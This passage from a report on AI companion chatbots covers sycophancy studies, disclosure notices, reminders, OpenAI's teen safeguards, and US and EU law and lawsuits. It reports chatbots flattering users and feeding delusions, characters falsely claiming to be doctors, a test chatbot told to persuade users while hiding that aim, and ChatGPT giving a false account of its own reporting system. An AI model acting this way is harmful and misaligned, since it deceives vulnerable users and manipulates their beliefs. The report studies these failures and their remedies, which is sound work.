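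With ordinary instructions, most of the eight models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Sycophancy failures ranged from 26.2% of conversations for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Seven models failed to give warranted support in at most 5.5% of conversations, while Grok failed to do so in 26.4%.

The instruction to be accurate reduced sycophancy in all eight models, by 24 to 57 percentage points. But failures of support also rose in every model, and the rise was statistically significant in five. About half of the support failures under this instruction were severe, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild.

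| Model and instructions | Sycophancy failures | Support failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | at most 1.8% |

*Source: Pulipaka and colleagues.*

Some of these failures are close to false statements, though a cold reply alone is not one. One of the researchers' rules forbids a model from inventing, exaggerating or dismissing what a user has been through, for example by describing a user as "traumatized" when they had only said they were frustrated. Models broke this rule in 2% of the support conversations with ordinary instructions and in 15% with the accuracy instruction. Telling a model to be factual may therefore make it less accurate about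 the user.

### Avoiding most of the trade-off

The "balanced" rows come from a third set of instructions, which Pulipaka and colleagues tried on four models. These instructions kept the rules about holding a position under pressure but told the model to be proportionately warm and to acknowledge what users disclosed. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, and support failures stayed as rare as before or became rarer. These results agree with the Oxford team's system prompt experiments and with Shi and colleagues' results for an adaptive tone.

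Careful wording seems necessary. In a smaller test with four models, a prompt that asked for accuracy and explicitly allowed warmth still raised support failures in two. The researchers adjusted the balanced instructions by hand until they scored well on this test, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

The failure rates do not measure how often models fail in ordinary conversations. The researchers wrote each scenario in two versions and preferred the one that a DeepSeek model failed, so the scenarios are unusually hard. The conversations were also short, and none involved a companion persona or a relationship lasting many sessions. However, both kinds of failure were most common in conversations about family and friends, which are typical subjects for a companion.

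Changing the model itself would be more thorough than adding instructions, but Pulipaka and colleagues say that no training method has yet been shown to fix sycophancy, and that even carefully filtered training data can produce it. They also advise against using their automated judge to train models, because a model could learn to score well without becoming more honest, a problem that also arises when companies train on users' approval.

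### What should a notice tell users?

Companies can also try to make users more cautious. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two notices on 1,500 UK adults. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 that was secretly instructed to win their support for a particular position. Only the notice differed between groups.

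| Notice | What it told users | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 12.6 points |
| Identity | The conversation partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and AI generated all its messages | 13.1 points |
| Identity and purpose | The same, plus that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had to hide this aim | 6.3 points |

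*Changes are on a scale from 0 to 100. Source: Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.*

Both notices appeared on a card that people had to keep open for at least ten seconds. The longer one quoted the chatbot's instructions. A banner then stayed above and below the chat, which read "you are chatting with an AI chatbot" in one group and "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" in the other.

The identity notice had no detectable effect on persuasion, how warmly people felt about the chatbot, or how manipulative they found it. Of the people who saw the notice, 98% remembered it afterwards. But 98% of those who didn't see it also knew they had been talking to an AI, so almost nobody learned anything new from the notice.

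For the same reason, the experiment can't show that such a notice is useless to someone who doesn't already know what it says. If only 2% of people were unaware and the notice protected them completely, the average change in attitude would fall by about 0.25 points (2% of 12.6), and the study was far too small to detect that. Bue might have been unaware too, but Meta's notice to him had scrolled off the screen, whereas the experiment's banners stayed in view.

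A notice stating the purpose roughly halved the effect. People who saw it were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and argued back more. About 15.5% explicitly disagreed with the chatbot in their messages, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They also felt somewhat colder towards it (about 5 points out of 100), but not detectably angrier.

The notice made people resist persuasion in general, which would include persuasion by true claims. A similar warning might have made the chatbots that argued people out of conspiracy theories less persuasive. The researchers add that the effect may wear off as people get used to such notices.

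This is difficult to apply to companions. A companion usually has no instruction to change the user's mind, and if its sycophancy comes from training, its system prompt might not reveal it. A company could instead disclose its commercial aim, such as earning more when users stay longer, or warn users that the companion tends to agree with them. No one seems to have tested such notices on companion users. A general warning may also be too weak, since Brooks and Eugene Torres both suspected their chatbots of flattery and still became more deluded.

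### Reminders that a companion is a machine

Some companies have their chatbots repeat throughout a conversation that they are not human, and some laws now require this. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo question the practice. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. For example, the teenagers who felt guilt or grief over a chatbot knew it was artificial.

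Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could backfire. People often confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or tell their colleagues, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine might therefore strengthen the bond. It might also make isolated users feel more alone, by reminding them that their only source of support isn't a person. They fear that in the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the companion, and they cite a young person whose final message expressed such a wish.

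Some evidence supports the first concern. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026), people who saw an AI as clearly non-human but felt that it followed their way of thinking had about 11 times a baseline group's odds of deep self-disclosure. This is a correlation, and the study did not test reminders. The concern about suicide is more speculative, because one message cannot show what a reminder would have done.

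These objections apply mainly to users who know they are talking to software. Reminders may be more useful to someone who is confused, or whose awareness has faded during months of role-play. The wording of reminders could matter too. "I am an AI" corrects only the belief that the companion is human, but many false statements are about other things, such as what the companion remembers or whether it has called for help. A reminder that the chatbot cannot contact anyone, shown when a user asks for help, would be more relevant to Zane Shamblin's situation than an hourly notice that the chatbot is software.

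Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, and they expect reminders to do less harm in conversations that are not emotionally intense. Until someone runs a trial with companion users, there will be little direct evidence of either the benefit or the danger.

### Banning particular claims

A company can also forbid its chatbots from claiming to be human or to hold a professional licence. These rules are easier to justify than a general demand for truth, because the claims are always false outside an obvious fiction and a company can recognize them without knowing anything about the user. People also use such claims to decide how much to trust everything else a chatbot tells them.

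But a ban has to cover more than a few phrases. A therapist character that never mentions a licence can still promise confidentiality, as all five did in the Character.AI tests. A model playing a neurosurgeon can fail to disclose that it is an AI without claiming to be human. Companies therefore also need a rule that chatbots must answer truthfully whenever a user sincerely asks who or what they are talking to. That rule must override the character's instructions, because a single line telling a model to hide its identity sharply reduced honest answers in *RealityTest*.

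Rules also need enforcement. Character.AI banned characters that give medical advice, for example, but they still appeared on the site. Simple filters would catch some violations but also block dialogue written for a novel, so a company would have to judge the conversation as a whole.

### Tests that resemble real use

Asking a companion chatbot a single factual question is a poor way to test it. In the conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, 94% of sycophancy failures and 99% of the most severe ones came after the first reply.

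Test results also depend on the interface used. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, which is quick and easy to automate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared this method with conversations in the ordinary chat interface and found large differences in the models' behaviour. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and encouraged delusions less, but even updated models behaved badly at substantial rates. Conversations with similar average scores also developed very differently from turn to turn. A chatbot that encourages a delusion early and then recovers could score about the same as one that gets steadily worse, though only the second is likely to leave the user in danger.

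A good test of a companion would run in the actual app, with its persona and memory switched on. Simulated users who are sad, affectionate or insistent would ask it questions with known answers over several sessions. Testers should also ask whether the companion is human, whether it can contact emergency services and what it remembers, since the company knows the correct answers.

Monitoring after release can catch what such tests miss. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, which suggests that software could have recognized the problem during the conversation. The flags would have helped only if they had led to action, such as a warning, a new conversation or human review.

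### OpenAI's current safeguards

OpenAI's safeguards against emotional dependence are strictest for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version, launched in August, for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. This version reminds users to take breaks and consistently identifies itself as AI. OpenAI also forbids it to speak romantically, foster emotional dependence or hint that it is conscious or has feelings.

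Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the model also can't use terms of endearment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, it shouldn't call itself a friend. These rules go further than a ban on claiming to be human, and would rule out "i love you, man", which ChatGPT wrote to Shamblin. But Shamblin was 23, so the teenage version would not have covered him.

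OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new model in September, states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships, whatever the user's age. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations based on real use. In some, involving self-harm or violence, the danger becomes clear only gradually, so the model has to recognize it from the whole conversation. OpenAI also describes a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, which could help when a user's condition worsens over weeks.

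A separate set of tests for users under 18 covers six categories, including emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six, although it improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

These tests measure whether replies break OpenAI's policies, which overlaps only partly with whether they are true. A model could avoid encouraging dependence and still invent a memory. OpenAI ran its general tests on difficult conversations without the product's safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, so the results may differ from what users see in the app. OpenAI also warns that its scores don't measure how often problems occur in ordinary use, because the test cases are deliberately hard.

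Testing for emotional reliance is fairly new. OpenAI introduced such a test in October 2025. That month, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced inadequate responses to distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI measured this reduction itself, using its own standard.

An outside assessment was much less favourable: in October 2026, Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Independent tests of the finished product are needed to find out whether a chatbot follows its company's rules.

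### When a safer model feels like a loss

Making a companion more truthful can hurt the people most attached to it. For example, many ChatGPT users were upset when the less sycophantic GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Part of what they missed may have been the flattery that had made GPT-4o dangerous.

These losses seem to cause more grief than losing an ordinary product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a survey asking Replika users how they would feel if they lost their companion or another favourite thing, such as an app, a car or a game character. They expected about the same disappointment in each case but more mourning for the companion, and only the loss of a beloved pet ranked higher. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to companion services, after which Reddit posts showed immediate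 increases in anxiety, stress, grief and language related to suicide. The posts may not reflect how people were doing, and they overrepresent heavy users.

How a company makes the change may affect how much it harms users. In the 30 disruptions, several reactions were worse when users had less support during the transition, though this is only a correlation. Boles reports that Replika users reacted more strongly than OpenAI users. Replika removed erotic role-play abruptly, whereas OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance. The products also differ in how intimate they are, so advance notice may not explain the gap.

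How a companion refuses may also matter. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), companions that had responded to sexual role-play suddenly answered "let's change the subject", which some users took as rejection. The paper cites research showing that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by their moral traits. If this also applies to companions, a change that seems cruel should hurt users more than one that makes a companion better informed.

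A developer might therefore be able to stop a companion from claiming to be human, or from inventing memories, while keeping its name, its tone and its accurate notes about the user. The developer could also give users advance notice, explain what will change, let them save their conversations, and tell them where to find human support. Keeping the old model available for a time would also soften the loss, but it would expose the most attached users to its false statements for longer.

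## What does the law require?

No general rule in the United States or the European Union requires an AI companion to tell the truth. Legislators have instead targeted two false claims, that a chatbot is human and that it is a licensed therapist or doctor. People harmed by other false statements usually have to rely on older laws on dangerous products, negligence or deceptive business practices. In the best-known of these cases, judges have so far decided only whether a claim may go ahead, not whether the company is liable.

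### Claims to be human

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to JCOTS, although the House of Representatives had approved a bill that would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. New York and California passed chatbot laws in 2025, and governors signed 16 more bills in the first seven months of 2026.

| Law | When notice is due | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
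| California, since January 2026 | If a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human. Users known to be minors always get notice, with a reminder at least every three hours | Injured users, who can sue |
| New York, since November 2025 | At the start of a conversation (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
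| EU AI Act, Article 50, since August 2026 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is AI | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

*Sources: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* and Mondaq (2026).*

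California's law covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, video game characters that stick to the game, and simple voice assistants. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The difference could matter for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which can evidently meet social needs, because OpenAI could argue that it didn't design ChatGPT to simulate a relationship. JCOTS reports concerns that the exemptions in California's law and in measures modeled on it could leave mainstream chatbots uncovered.

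The EU rule largely avoids this problem because it applies to any AI system meant to interact directly with people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions as an example. The EU postponed one part of Article 50 to 2 December 2026 for existing products, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this part concerns marking AI-generated content.

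For adults, California's test depends on what a reasonable person would believe. Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who set out to meet "Big sis Billie", had suffered a stroke and may have been easier to mislead than this hypothetical reasonable person. The EU's exception for obvious cases uses a similar standard, but the Commission tells companies to consider everyone likely to use the product, including children and the elderly.

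The Billie case also shows why a notice at the start of a chat may not be enough. Bue's chat had one, and a conversation that short could easily end before a three-hour reminder appeared. Neither California's law nor New York's notice rule expressly forbids a chatbot from giving the notice and then claiming to be a real woman.

The Commission's guidelines come closer to addressing this. They call for disclosure whenever a user asks what the system is, or when the conversation suggests that the user is confused about it. Bue's messages met both conditions. The guidelines also say that AI companions will likely need to give repeated reminders, although there is little evidence on whether reminders work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

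### Who can sue over a missing notice?

New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. In the EU, users can complain to a national authority, but the AI Act doesn't itself give them a claim for damages.

California lets a user who is injured by a violation sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Injury from a missing notice may be hard to show, since most users already know their companion is software and would have behaved the same way with a notice.

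The parents in *Emma v. Google* have included a claim under this law, according to the EdTech Law Center. They will probably have to persuade the court that Gemini, which appeared in Emma's search results, counts as a companion chatbot. Even then, the stricter duties towards minors apply only if Google knew that Emma was a minor. She used a school-issued laptop, which may help her parents show this.

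### Claims to be a therapist or doctor

States have gone further on health care, banning certain claims and services outright. California's Assembly Bill 489, in effect since January 2026, forbids AI products from using terms or phrases that falsely imply their advice comes from a licensed health professional. The law covers a product's behaviour as well as its advertising, so a character's claim to be licensed could violate it even if made only during a conversation.

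*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A companion that provides therapy can violate such a ban even if it admits it has no licence. Illinois, for example, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work but does not allow AI to provide therapy itself.

Regulators can also use much older laws against practising medicine without a licence. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character called Emilie, which allegedly presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks the court to stop the alleged unlawful practice of medicine. The state does not have to show that anyone was injured, which is the hardest thing to prove in most chatbot cases. The court would still have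 to decide whether a character's words amount to practising medicine. The company could answer that Emilie was fiction, since it tells users that its characters are not real people.

Several companies' chatbots had the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test of popular companion and role-playing chatbots by the news organization Spotlight PA, in which characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. The reporter had selected or created doctor characters and asked them for diagnoses, so the test shows that these products can give false licence numbers, but not how often users encounter them.

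Other states have focused on marketing. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that their promotion of ChatGPT led ordinary consumers to believe it had clinical expertise. JCOTS also describes an investigation that Texas opened in August 2025 into whether Meta and Character.AI misled people by marketing chatbots as mental health tools.

### Other false statements

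Suppose an AI companion tells a user that their chest pain is only anxiety. It has not said that it is human or a doctor, so the user or their family would probably have to rely on one of four broader kinds of legal claim.

| Type of claim | What the claimant must generally show | How it might apply to the chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous, even if the company was careful | Training made the chatbot agree with users' own diagnoses |
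| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care | It released the chatbot without testing its replies about urgent symptoms |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a risk and gave no adequate warning | It knew that the chatbot reassured people with serious symptoms |
| Consumer protection | The company's conduct was unfair or deceptive | It advertised the chatbot as a reliable source of health advice |

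*A simplified outline. The details vary from state to state, and the first three also require proof that the company's conduct caused the harm.*

Lawyers often combine claims of design defects, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition in one suit. Two suits against OpenAI concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Courthouse News reports that both estates make all four claims, including violations of California's unfair competition law. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss one of the suits, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* (Daily Journal, 2026), or pause it while the other went ahead in state court. He doubted that the state case would settle every issue. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

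Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) predicts that claimants will emphasize failure to warn and any evidence that companies concealed risks. This approach helps with claims about false statements, because a company's internal tests may show that it knew its chatbot was sycophantic, even if nobody there knew what the chatbot would tell a particular user. But claimants usually have to show that a warning would have changed what the user did, and a general warning might not have changed much about how someone acted if they already suspected flattery.

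### Is the chatbot defective, or only its words?

Product liability law developed for things like faulty brakes, and American courts have been reluctant to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher, holding that product liability did not cover the ideas and expression in a book.

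A chatbot's false advice resembles the encyclopedia's, but a company also builds the system that produces it. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, distinguished the system from its output in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI character. Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* quotes Conway's conclusion that the app is a product where the claims concern its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

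This gives claimants a reason to criticize the chatbot's design instead of what it said. A suit arguing that the chatbot was wrong about the chest pain looks like the mushroom case, while one arguing that the company rewarded agreement until the chatbot stopped contradicting frightened users looks more like a claim about faulty brakes. The same conversation could support both arguments, and courts will have to decide how far a company can separate its product from what the product says.

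Defamation law, by contrast, deals with falsehood. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a claim that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. The judge has not decided whether Google is liable. Defamation requires a false statement about a person to be made to someone else, so it would not normally cover what a companion tells users about themselves. It might cover false claims about a user's relatives, such as Gemini's alleged statement to Jonathan Gavalas that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

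Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge would not rule out at this early stage that a chatbot can review its own programming. Courts should treat a chatbot's statements about itself cautiously, since ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks a detailed and entirely false account of its own reporting system.

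### Proving that the statement caused the harm

Courts generally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, or whether that conduct was a substantial factor in it. They also ask whether the harm was foreseeable. In the chest pain example, the family would have to show that the user believed the chatbot, delayed treatment as a result, and would probably have recovered with earlier care. A chat log alone is rarely enough to prove all of this.

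Two recent suits allege this kind of chain. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT mixed inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman to stop taking the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If the logs support these allegations, causation may be easier to prove than in a suicide case, because doctors can testify about what the missed treatment would have done.

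In suicide cases, companies often point to other causes. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. OpenAI answered that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

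A company can be liable for making an existing illness worse, because injury law has long required defendants to take people as they find them. The family still has to prove that the chatbot made the illness worse, which was difficult even for the psychiatrists in the San Francisco case. The repeated referrals are good evidence that some safeguards worked, but they would not correct a harmful reply elsewhere in the conversation.

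OpenAI also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT, and pointed to terms of use that tell people not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. A jury might accept this defense if an adult had used the product against clear advice. It is less convincing if the product encouraged the user to trust it above other people, or if the user was a child, since the law generally expects less caution from children.

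Foreseeability is harder to prove when the user harms someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

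### Free speech

In the Garcia case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, barred the whole suit. AEI quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims against media companies over protected expression. The company could argue that if a novelist is not liable for a reader's suicide, the maker of a fictional character should not be liable for a user's.

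FIRE, a free-speech group, reports in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, and calls her analysis cursory. Reason objects that she herself referred to the chatbot's output as expression. According to Futurism, she dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the product liability claims proceed.

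The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, overstates the decision when it presents it as showing that the First Amendment does not protect Character.AI. The judge also accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. That might be a stronger argument than asserting its own, since the right to free speech includes a right to receive it, and many adults want to hear what their companions say.

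Higher courts may never review the ruling, because Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, including Garcia's. Fortune (2026) reports that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Other claimants continue to sue, and in October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three new negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

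Companies might also challenge the state notice laws on free-speech grounds. A duty to state one plain fact, that the chatbot is AI, should be easier to defend than a duty to say only true things, which would leave officials and judges to decide what is true in millions of private conversations.

### What the rules leave out

Suppose a companion discloses at the start that it is AI and never claims to have a licence, but tells a woman that her sister secretly resents her and misremembers her father as always absent. It could still satisfy every notice law described here. If she broke off contact with her family as a result, she might have no physical injury or financial loss on which to base a claim, and no way to prove what her sister really felt.

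California requires operators to have a protocol that refers suicidal users to a crisis service. Such a protocol could have put Zane Shamblin in touch with a real person sooner. But the law does not expressly forbid some false statements a chatbot makes about the system itself, such as a promise that a human is taking over. Claimants would have to argue that the promise made the product defective or deceptive.

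European law has two broader rules that might help. The AI Act bans deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That could apply to a companion that systematically misled users to keep them from leaving, but probably not to an isolated hallucination. Data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for corrections. The woman could ask the company to correct a stored note about her father, but she would first have to notice the mistake.

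Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) suggests that the state regulate the design of chatbots instead of their content. Its options include requiring companies to offer a default model with limited sycophancy, assess emotional risks and report harmful incidents to the state. A regulator could then act on a chatbot's pattern of agreeing with users without deciding whether what they said about their families was true. But the regulator would first need a reliable way to measure sycophancy.
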